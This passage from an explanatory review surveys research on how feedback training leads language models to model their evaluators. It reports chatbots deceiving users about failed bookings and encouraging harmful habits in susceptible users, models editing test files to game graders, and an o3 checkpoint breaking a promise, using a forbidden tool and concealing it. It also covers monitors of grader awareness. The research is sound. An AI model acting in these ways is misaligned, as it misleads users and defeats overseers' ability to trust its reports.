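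The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF had these effects on readers. A narrower result remains. When the system couldn't find the truth and the evaluator couldn't check it, training produced wrong answers that persuaded people who did have the passage. A model that has seen a tenth of the passage is also mostly guessing and then arguing for its guess. That is quite different from the human simulator in the vault, which gives the false answer even though the true one is available to it.

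Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments, without human judges. After training, 28 per cent of the answers were still wrong, and nobody has tested whether those answers had become more persuasive. The team didn't rerun the programming experiment, where the model saw incomplete problem descriptions about a third of the time, but they would be somewhat surprised if the incomplete descriptions explained most of the effect on programmers.

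### Feedback before and after the outcome

Even a careful rater can't see an outcome that hasn't happened yet. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this problem with a shopping assistant. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and can learn which products have it only from the assistant. The customer's true utility is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks the feature. For a product that has it, the utility is the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 gets 0.8.

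A large language model played the customer. When it rated the conversation immediately, ratings rose during training while the customer's true utility fell below zero. One assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none were. Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customer a simulated outcome of the purchase before it gave a rating. With this change, ratings and utility rose together. Assistants trained this way also did better on both measures in a study with human participants.

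The method works by separating the rating from the customer's expectations. An assistant can raise those expectations by exaggerating, but it can't change a simulated outcome that doesn't depend on what it said. The assistant also doesn't need to understand a particular customer to exaggerate, since praising every product will please most people in the short term.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but on a shopping benchmark the model used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and unverified claims. It also did more *paltering*, which means misleading someone with true statements. A rater who checked each statement separately would not catch paltering.

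### Users who reward harmful answers

User ratings cost developers much less than ratings from paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated what might happen if developers trained models directly on user ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. In each round, training encouraged the replies in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and discouraged those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

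| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Personal problems | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Travel and event bookings | Apparent success, because they couldn't see that the booking had failed | Report a success that hadn't happened, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky choice | A good experience after taking the risk | Leave out the drawbacks |
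| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's views, however extreme |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds. The booking case closely resembles the silent installation, because no user can see the failure and the chatbot can mislead them all in the same way. The first setting is different because many people who ask for help with gambling or drinking would presumably give a low rating to a chatbot that told them to carry on.

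### Telling users apart

Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users in the first setting susceptible, meaning that those users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

An example with invented ratings shows that encouragement would raise a chatbot's average rating only if the chatbot could tell which users would rate encouragement highly. Suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and honest advice 5, while other users rate encouragement 2 and honest advice 7. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible, honest advice for everyone averages 6.96 and encouragement for everyone averages 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the rest honest advice averages 7.04.

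In the main experiment, the chatbot could easily identify susceptible users, because each conversation came with a profile that described the user as, for example, gullible or independent. But it didn't need such an obvious clue. In another version, where half the users were susceptible, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster with these profiles than with ones that mentioned gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with users described as gullible.

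A language model could not have learned from pretraining text that people who like red will reward encouragement to gamble, so the chatbot could have learned this only from the ratings. It therefore contains an evaluator model, though a very small one that may be just a single link between a colour and a reward. Training may have produced that link by blind selection, as it did the robot's hand position. But while the robot could put its hand in the same place for every evaluator, the chatbot's policy had to include a way to predict which users would approve.

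Another version gave both groups identical opening messages, so the only clues came from what users said later. The chatbot behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with the others. It was clearly detecting some difference between the users, though it made many mistakes.

The researchers also let a chatbot write down its reasoning before it replied. This chatbot had been trained with users of whom 10 per cent were susceptible. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it rarely stated openly harmful motives. The written reasoning may not reflect what produced the advice, so this is only weak evidence about whether the chatbot was thinking about ratings.

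Paid raters would be harder to target in this way. Williams and colleagues point out that a system usually knows nothing about which rater will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. The main exception is when raters hold the conversations themselves, because what they write reveals information about them.

Selective behaviour is also hard to detect. With 2 per cent of users susceptible, the trained chatbot did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the chatbot from reporting false bookings, but it then more often steered users away from booking at all.

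### Simulated users and small models

The users in these experiments were language models, and the researchers had set many of them up to reward bad behaviour. Some of the situations were also artificial, such as the one where the booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues concede this, but argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would reward the same behaviour. Repeating the experiments on real people would be expensive and possibly unethical.

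They also cited the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that similar effects occur with human raters. That support is weaker than it seemed in 2024, because Carroll, who co-led the work on simulated users, later co-wrote the critique of the study. The critics still accept that training on user feedback has misled people in practice, but they have doubts about paid raters.

Another limitation is that the models were small. Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models, but even the largest, with 27 billion parameters, is far less capable than current systems. Greater capability could reduce the harm, because a system that can find the right answer has less to gain from a persuasive wrong one, as the rerun of the reading experiment suggests. But a more capable system could probably also recognize a susceptible user from much fainter clues.

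Developers who trained on real users' reactions have reported milder problems. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a chatbot trained to earn "Love" reactions began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!", which were common in earlier messages that had earned those reactions. The share of its responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.8 per cent under the strongest version of the training and to 2.0 per cent under a moderate one.

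*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of a chatbot already in use, explains how such a habit can arise. Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends with thanks and good nights, so a model trained to predict these ratings learns to favour that language. Users also tend not to rate clarifying questions, which teaches the model to prefer long answers. The developers concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward and now use them only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers.

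Saying goodbye too often works on users in general and requires no knowledge of any one of them. These reports therefore provide no evidence that training on real feedback has taught a chatbot to single out susceptible people. They don't rule it out either, because harm to one user in fifty would barely change an average over all users.

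## Telling a learned habit from a model of the evaluator

A chatbot that says goodbye too often may have picked up a phrase that scores well, or it may be predicting, message by message, what its users will rate highly. The transcripts could look the same either way. But if the chatbot found out that users had started to dislike these goodbyes, it would stop if it was choosing its words by predicting ratings, whereas a habit would continue until further training removed it.

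A *habit*, in this sense, is behaviour that stays the same when the system's beliefs about its evaluator change. Habits can still depend on the situation. In the experiment with favourite colours, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who liked red, because those users rewarded it. If it later learned that users who liked blue now wanted encouragement instead, it might start encouraging them, or it might carry on as before. If it carried on, its small evaluator model would have become a habit that new information couldn't change.

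The difference matters when developers try to correct a system. If a chatbot hides errors out of habit, penalizing hidden errors should weaken the habit. But if it hides them because it predicts that the grader won't notice, the same penalty may only teach it that this grader does notice, and it could go on hiding errors elsewhere.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this difference. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what will score well. Scoring well isn't enough to qualify because, as Turner argued, a system can earn reward without representing it. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake as well as models that want approval so that their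 developers won't modify them. Either kind would behave differently once it believed that the grader rewarded something else.

### Why reading the model's reasoning is not enough

Searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a grader is the easiest approach, but it can miss beliefs that the model acts on without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues ran tests designed to bring out reward-seeking on two *checkpoints* (copies saved at different points in training) of o3, an older OpenAI reasoning model. The checkpoints wrote about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. Even when a model writes about its grader, it's often unclear whether that reasoning led to the action.

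Another approach is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, while data attached to the request indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint of o3 disregarded the user. However, other models recognized tests of this kind, and one reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Siding with users in these tests therefore doesn't show whether a model cares about them or is trying to impress whoever is running the test.

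### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs before testing it. They began with a choice of coding style that has no right answer, such as whether to build a Python list with a list comprehension or a for-loop. For each party whose preferences might matter, they described an imaginary world in which that party prefers one style. A language model broke each description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers.

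Training a model to predict the text of such documents, as in pretraining, can make it treat their contents as true. The documents describe what each party prefers but never show an AI system acting on those preferences, because if they did, the model could imitate that system whatever it believed about the grader.

One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. A second copy trains on documents in which the preferences are the other way round. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the researchers subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's:

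$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

Invented rates show how the gap separates the possibilities.

| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of writing comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Follows the grader | 95% | 10% | +85 points |
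| Follows the users | 10% | 95% | −85 points |

A gap of zero could also mean that the documents didn't change the model's beliefs, or that the model didn't recall them while it was coding. The method is therefore better at detecting the use of a model of the evaluator than at ruling it out.

Højmark and colleagues report the gap for most comparisons in log-odds instead of percentage points, so that a style a model almost never uses doesn't look immune to influence. In log-odds, a rise from 1 to 5 per cent is about as large as a rise from 50 to 84 per cent.

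### Why one authority is not enough

A simpler version of the experiment, involving only the grader, might not distinguish a reward-seeker from a model that wanted to please users. The researchers would teach a model that the grader rewards comprehensions, and see whether it wrote more of them. A model that wanted to please users might infer that users like comprehensions, since a well-designed grader rewards what users like, and write more of them for that reason.

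In early trials, the researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about an invented European law requiring code to use comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must want its code to comply with the law, so it wrote comprehensions. Behaviour in these trials changed by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described, so the researchers couldn't tell which party a model was trying to please.

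Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. Giving two parties opposite preferences prevents it, because a model that believes users prefer loops can't write comprehensions to please them. The researchers compared four parties: OpenAI's grader, the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, and European law. They expected the law to affect a model's code least, which made it a useful baseline.

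### Models with known aims

To check the method, the researchers needed models whose aims they already knew, so they made three from gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. For each, they gave gpt-oss-120b tasks in which the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, and told it to serve one of the three. They kept the runs in which it did so, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party appeared to be its own goal, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on the edited runs.

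On short Python problems, the method identified the right party for all three models. For example, when the documents set the grader against users, the model trained to please graders favoured the grader by 81 percentage points.

The results for the model trained to please users were less clear. On three other sets of coding tasks, its average gap leaned slightly towards the grader, although it had moved towards users compared with the original gpt-oss-120b. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model, because the original already leaned towards the grader and the training to please users had worked least well. When asked directly whom it served, this model named users 82 per cent of the time, whereas the model trained to please graders named the grader 99 per cent of the time.

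These checks show that the method can recover an aim that researchers deliberately instilled with examples that stated it explicitly. An aim that emerges during reinforcement learning could be harder to detect.

### More reinforcement learning, more attention to the grader

The researchers then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three choices of coding style, six pairs of parties and both directions of preference. They tested every copy on 14 sets of coding tasks.

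The gap in favour of the grader grew on average during training, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Training had therefore not made the model more responsive to preferences in general.

Later checkpoints might just be better at absorbing documents. The comparison between the other parties doesn't fully rule this out, because better absorption would strengthen a model's preference for the grader only if the model already had one. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations, including the longer reasoning of later checkpoints, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise.

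The growth also varied by task. It was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved breaking a promise, but smaller and less certain on programming exercises the model did as an agent and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma.

### Breaking a promise

Coding style is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while leaders demand honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

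The model then had to complete a programming task that required a certain file-editing tool. To get the necessary permissions, it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use that tool. It could keep the promise and report that it couldn't finish the task, or break the promise and finish it.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion | Gap |
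|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the beliefs roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 for the late one. A habit of finishing tasks alone would have produced similar rates in both columns.

In one transcript the researchers selected as an example, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership would regard a broken commitment as a failure, but also reasoned that the task's tests would fail if it kept its word. It made the promise, used the tool anyway, and didn't tell the user.

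The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time even before it had seen any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion hardly changed its behaviour, perhaps because it already behaved as if the grader did. Nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises, and the researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model somewhat more honest in general.

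The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified a report to regulators. What the model believed about the grader affected its behaviour only slightly at the early checkpoint but heavily at the late one.

### Models that learned to cheat

Redwood Research supplied two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is computed. It had trained them on programming tasks that rewarded any solution the unit tests accepted, and both learned to edit the test files.

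A model could do this out of a narrow habit of editing any test file it finds, but that habit would not affect whether it writes comprehensions or loops. Yet when Højmark and colleagues applied their method, both models followed the grader's preferred coding style more than the original models did. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap on short Python problems rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

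The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught something broader than test editing. The smaller effect in Kimi K2.5 matches Redwood's impression that this model had absorbed the training less strongly. The effect may also be smaller because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and leadership, which have no obvious authority over another company's model.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that training would favour an evaluator model over a collection of habits because paying attention to the grader is useful under almost any reward. A system trained on 1,000 kinds of task, each with its own scoring quirks, could learn 1,000 separate habits, or it could learn to work out what each grader probably checks. The second strategy would also help on a kind of task it had never seen. If every grader had the same quirk, though, a single habit would work just as well.

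### Where these results apply

The o3 checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so they are not the model that OpenAI released. Safety training might reduce reward-seeking, or it might teach a model to behave well where it expects a grader to check. The original gpt-oss-120b, a finished model, already favoured the grader by 33 points, so reward-seeking isn't confined to unfinished models. That figure is less reliable than the increases, because if the documents about graders were more convincing than those about users, that could inflate every gap in the grader's favour. It wouldn't explain why the gap grew between two versions of a model given the same documents.

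Nearly all the tasks were short programming tasks, where tests and scores are routine. A model that attends closely to graders on these tasks might not do so when someone asks for advice about a quarrel, so Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training also comes from only one run of one family of models.

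The use of implanted beliefs is another limitation. Training on the documents may have changed more than the targeted beliefs, and future models might recognize such beliefs as planted. Because the experiment gives the model information about the grader, it shows that a late checkpoint acts on such information when given it, but not how much the model had worked out for itself during training.

### Signs of a grader inside the network

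Researchers can also look for an evaluator model in a network's activations. Højmark and colleagues summarize findings from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8. Early in training, the model wrote guesses about what a grader would check and adjusted its output to match. A monitor of the model's activations also detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

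Anthropic investigated further in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same network with different safeguards. The researchers used a tool that translates activations into short English descriptions. They applied it to 50 random points in each coding transcript and had another copy of Claude judge whether the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader. The descriptions can contain invented details, and they show only that the network associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about that concept.

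Most of the awareness was passive, a mere association with being graded. In some transcripts it was what Anthropic calls exploitative, meaning the model seemed to be considering how a grader would interpret its actions. In one example from Anthropic's wider monitoring, the model found the finished solution to a task in the project's history and matched its own work to it. Its written reasoning presented this as ordinary engineering, but the description of its activations mentioned reasoning that had to look like good engineering practice and not just like matching the grader.

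Exploitative awareness occurred almost only in training tasks where Anthropic thought models could easily exploit an AI judge. In those tasks, both kinds of awareness became more common during training, though the passive kind increased more. A second method, which compared activations with those produced by prompts about grading, gave broadly similar results. A third, meant to split activations into separate concepts, did not detect grader awareness.

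To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about writing code with its activations on similar prompts that mentioned grading or exploiting a judge. They then used the difference to suppress grader awareness while the model worked. Three habits of presentation became less common:

- flagging minor decisions as judgement calls
- drawing attention to its own good conduct
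- announcing that it was following the user's instructions

The model's reward for how it behaved in these tasks also fell. Its solutions seemed to stay much the same, although Anthropic didn't measure this, and suppressing the awareness didn't egregiously increase misaligned behaviour. The awareness therefore helped cause some of the behaviour that graders rewarded, mostly the superficial parts.

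Grader awareness was low in transcripts of real use inside Anthropic. When the researchers edited training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common and the reward fell, but grader awareness fell only modestly. So something else about the training prompts must also bring out these habits. Anthropic ran all these experiments on a version of the model other than the one it released, and warns that the released version could differ significantly.

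Suppressing a model's representation of being graded shows that the representation affects the output, but not how the model uses it. The model could be inferring what this particular grader would like to read, or the representation could trigger a few fixed phrases. Suppression would reduce those phrases in either case, because it removes the representation without giving the model any new information about what the grader wants.

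### Reflexes in everyday use

The blogger nostalgebraist made a similar point about the suppression experiment in a 2026 essay, as part of a wider argument about which flaws reinforcement learning leaves behind. Nostalgebraist distinguishes *reflexes*, which persist whatever the model learns during a conversation, from *flexible reward pursuit*, which changes in response to what the model learns, and argues that the flaws people meet in everyday use are almost all reflexes.

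The main example is Fable's writing style. When a user says that its displays of candour are irritating, Fable can agree and even explain why they don't work on that user, but it still has great difficulty stopping. The blogger suspects that someone at Anthropic expected such phrases to make a good impression, and that an AI judge then rewarded the phrases themselves. A model can satisfy such a judge with the same phrases every time, so it doesn't need to model the reader.

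This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a user's complaint gives Fable new information only about the user. If the judge rewards certain phrases whether or not the user likes them, a model that predicted the judge perfectly would also keep using them. Only new information about the judge could distinguish a learned habit from a model of the evaluator. One could train one copy of Fable on documents in which graders reward these phrases and another on documents in which graders penalize them, then see whether the two copies write differently.

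The rest of the essay is about cheating. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, which evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Yet nostalgebraist used that model almost every day and rarely saw it cheat. A model that always pursued a score would waste much of its time looking for answer keys that don't exist, and few people would find it useful.

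The proposed explanation is that models pursue reward mainly in situations that look graded, such as a self-contained task whose result a program can check. In an ordinary conversation about software design, the same model uses the skills it learned in training without looking for a score. People similarly use exam tricks in an exam but not at work.

Informal experience supports this. When nostalgebraist gave Claude models a numerical score to improve, they pursued the score and neglected everything else. When the prompt instead described the same criteria as what the user wanted, the models used better judgement. nostalgebraist presents this as an anecdote and the wider explanation as a hypothesis for others to test.

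### Schoen's reply

Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the study with Højmark, replied that nostalgebraist was relying too much on personal experience and that others often see models cheat in ordinary coding work. Schoen cited the experiments with implanted beliefs as evidence that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants.

Schoen also questioned how surprising the good behaviour is. The essay treats skill at open-ended software design as having carried over from training on checkable tasks. Schoen thinks laboratories probably also train models on such work directly, using AI judges with criteria written by other models. If so, a model could be behaving well in those conversations because a grader had rewarded it for doing so.

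The blogger replied that the experiments were already convincing and that the essay cites them. The blogger added that the essay's argument allows for some cheating in everyday work, because some everyday tasks look as if they will be graded. Schoen considered this a far weaker claim than the essay had seemed to make. By the end, both accepted that models can adapt to their beliefs about a grader and that whether they do depends on the situation. They still disagreed about how often this happens in ordinary use.

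Anthropic found that grader awareness was common in some training tasks and rare in real use, which fits the view that the situation matters. But tasks that look graded also tend to be long and to run without a person checking in, so the appearance of grading may not cause the difference. An experiment could test this by giving a model the same long task with and without a visible score.

### Creating, sharpening or using a model of people

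The claim that feedback teaches a pretrained language model to model people could mean three things. Feedback might create a model of people that wasn't there before. It might make an existing one more accurate. Or it might lead the system to use its existing model of people to guide answers where it didn't use it before.

The evidence mostly suggests that human feedback does not create an AI system's model of its evaluators. Large pretrained models already matched their answers to a user's politics before any rater had scored them, and a direction for sycophancy appeared very early in OLMo 3's pretraining. Feedback can still teach a model small facts about particular evaluators, such as the link between a user's favourite colour and a high rating.

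To test for sharpening, researchers could ask a model before and after RLHF to predict which of two answers new raters will prefer. They would also need to compare its accuracy on unrelated predictions, because training might make it better at answering all kinds of questions. Neither Højmark and colleagues nor Anthropic ran such a test. Anthropic found that grader awareness became more common during training, but this doesn't show that the model got better at predicting the grader's judgments.

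The experiments with implanted beliefs mainly test how much a model uses its beliefs about the grader. The early and late checkpoints of o3 were given the same documents about the same grader, but the gap in broken promises grew from 16 points in the early checkpoint to 78 in the late one. If both checkpoints absorbed the documents about equally well, the main difference between them was how much those beliefs guided their behavior.

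However, the grader in those documents scored code automatically. To predict its scores, an AI system needs to know which features of a program raise them, and these may have little to do with what any person believes or wants. During training, the system's beliefs about what users and OpenAI's leaders wanted became less prominent relative to its beliefs about the grader. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a system to use a model of its evaluator, but it provides little evidence about models of people.

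Testing whether human feedback teaches a system to model its evaluators would require repeating the experiment on checkpoints from an RLHF run, with documents that describe human raters and users as having opposite preferences. If later checkpoints increasingly sided with the raters, the feedback would have taught the system to use a model of people.

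## AI judges in place of human raters

If rewarding a system for human raters' approval gives it a reason to model people, replacing the raters with a language model would remove that reason only if the new judge's verdicts didn't depend on what people believe or like. They probably do, because a language model learns to judge mostly from people.

### Constitutional AI, step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels marking answers as harmful. They began with a chatbot trained on human feedback to be helpful, which also helped with harmful requests. When a user asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommended an app. The researchers told the chatbot to criticize its answer in light of a written principle and then rewrite it. The new answer advised against the idea as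 an invasion of the neighbour's privacy. The chatbot did this four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, each time using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones.

The second stage works like RLHF, except that a language model rates the answers instead of a person. The fine-tuned model generates two answers to a prompt. A language model, usually one that has only been pretrained, is given the conversation, a principle from a second list of 16, and the two answers labelled A and B. The probability it assigns to each letter as the next word is used as the rating, so 70 per cent for A counts as a 70 per cent preference for A. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the chatbot.

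People still took part in most of this:

| Part of the process | What people contributed |
|---|---|
| The principles | Researchers wrote them, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way |
| The judge | It learned from text that people wrote, and saw a few prepared examples of the task |
| The harmful prompts | Crowd-workers wrote about 42,000 of them, and a model wrote the rest |
| The reward model | It also learned from about 135,000 human comparisons of how helpful answers were |

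People no longer label the harmful answers, but they are still the standard the judge applies. Under one principle, the judge must choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". To do this, it has to predict what an idealized person would say, and a system trained on the judge's verdicts does better the more closely it matches that prediction.

### What a judge can have that a rater lacks

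Even so, written principles can avoid some of the biases in human choices. Crowd-workers had rewarded Anthropic's earlier chatbots for evasive replies to harmful requests, and those chatbots often gave stock refusals to sensitive questions. The model trained on the AI judge's choices was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Bai and colleagues suspect that the crowd-workers' old instructions encouraged evasion, so better instructions might have achieved some of the same improvement.

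Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports supervision by explicit rules or by other models. If sycophancy comes from raters' preferences, a judge that doesn't share those preferences won't train it into the model.

An AI judge can also work under better conditions than a human rater. The readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment had three minutes for a long passage, but a language model can read all of it every time. A developer can also give the model the correct answer, let it search for sources or run code, and have it reason before it decides. Bai and colleagues tested AI judges on 438 comparisons, about half of which they had written to be harder than an earlier set. Large models were noticeably more accurate when they reasoned first, and their accuracy came close to that of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

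Each time these advantages remove a predictable error, there is one fewer question on which a false answer scores higher than a true one. A developer can also rewrite an AI judge's instructions in an afternoon, which is much easier than correcting a misconception shared by thousands of raters.

### A copy of the rater

A reward model is harder to call independent, because it is built to predict what raters would choose. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue, one speaker proposes training a reward model on people's scores for a fixed collection of descriptions, perhaps from news reports and fiction. The raters would never see the system's own outputs, so the system couldn't learn which misrepresentations get past them. The speaker then concedes that this "just pushes the problem back one step", because the system would learn to exploit the reward model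 as it would have exploited the raters.

The dialogue starts from Yudkowsky's point that the best predictor of people's ratings also predicts their errors. If so, making a reward model more accurate doesn't solve the problem, since its accuracy is measured against the raters' choices. A perfect copy of the rater who is wrong about 100 questions in 1,000 would be wrong about the same 100. A system would gain as much by predicting the copy as by predicting the rater.

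The second speaker argues that a reward model can be slightly wrong as long as it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes wildly wrong about what people want. The first speaker thinks that enough varied examples might still identify a good enough concept. Neither speaker offers measurements to support these claims.

Real reward models aren't exact copies of human raters either. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared the choices of four reward models with those of people. Across the five features they tested, people slightly disliked the exaggerated feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model moderately favoured it (+0.36). The training data partly explain the difference. When only one of two answers used jargon, for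 instance, raters had chosen that answer 54.4 per cent of the time, and a reward model can learn to favour jargon more consistently than the raters did. An AI system trained with that reward model would be rewarded for jargon that people don't like.

### Flattery, padding and tone

Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges chose sycophantic answers more often than people did. They wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy, and paired a plain answer to each with one that agreed excessively. People chose the sycophantic answer about half the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Reward models chose it about as often as people did.

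Many of this test's questions had no correct answer, so it measures whether judges prefer effusive agreement more than whether they accept false claims. It is also small, and the judges are now old. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, by changing details that shouldn't affect a verdict. They counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again.

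Some biases had nearly disappeared in the newer judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 and 21 per cent for two from 2024. But the newer judges reacted to emotional tone and citations as much as the older ones had, and all five now marked down a good answer if it was padded. On factual questions, they picked the clearer of two correct answers 94 to 98 per cent of the time, but only 77 to 84 per cent of the time after the researchers padded one of the answers or changed its tone.

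Whether a change of tone altered the verdict depended mostly on the answer and hardly at all on the judge. Some rewrites changed the verdict of nearly every judge, and others of almost none. A developer who trains a system with one company's judge and checks it with another's may have a much less independent check than it seems. Lukassen and colleagues caution that the rewrites may have made some answers less clear, in which case the judges were right to change their verdicts, and that only human judgements of the same answers could settle this.

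A single judge is also more consistent than a crowd of raters. Given the same prompt twice, the five newer judges repeated 91 to 98 per cent of their verdicts on a broad set of user questions. If 30 per cent of raters get a certain kind of question wrong, a system that can't tell who will judge its answer still scores best by answering truthfully. But if one judge gets 30 per cent of those questions wrong, and always the same ones, a system that learns which ones can score higher by answering them falsely.

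### Training against a judge

A biased judge may not produce a biased system, because the system might not discover the judge's errors during training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. They then trained small chatbots against each judge and had gpt-oss-120b score the results.

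Chatbots trained against the non-reasoning judges soon learned to exploit them. Their training scores kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Against the reasoning judges, both scores rose, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the chatbots had learned a general way of misleading judges that had little to do with answering the request well. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On a public creative writing test judged by GPT-4.1, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time.

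More thinking time had made the judges better at imitating the standard, gpt-oss-120b, and the chatbot then exploited a weakness in the standard itself, although the researchers had added a rule to the scoring instructions to prevent such outputs. An ordinary check would not have predicted the difference between the two kinds of judges, because after training they agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed set of answers.

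The chatbot didn't need to know anything about people to do this, and perhaps not much about the judge. One strategy worked for many requests, so the chatbot could have learned it as a habit through trial and error. Bai and colleagues had seen a milder case in 2022, when too much training led their model to tell most people who sent harmful prompts that "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Instructions that reward agreement

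A developer who wants a kind, supportive assistant may unintentionally write instructions that favour sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

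They chose 20 values that seemed likely to cause this problem and wrote two sets of instructions for each, one that promoted the value and one that promoted its opposite. They then trained copies of a small Llama model against a judge using each set. After 1,000 steps, the copies agreed inappropriately with users this often:

| Instructions to the judge | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Promote the value | 39.88% |
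| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Promote its opposite | 36.93% |

The gap between the first and last rows grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, and was still growing when training ended, at 2.95 points. For supportiveness alone, it reached almost 6 points. These are small effects, and the researchers had picked the values to produce them. With 20 values picked at random, some instructions increased sycophancy and others reduced it.

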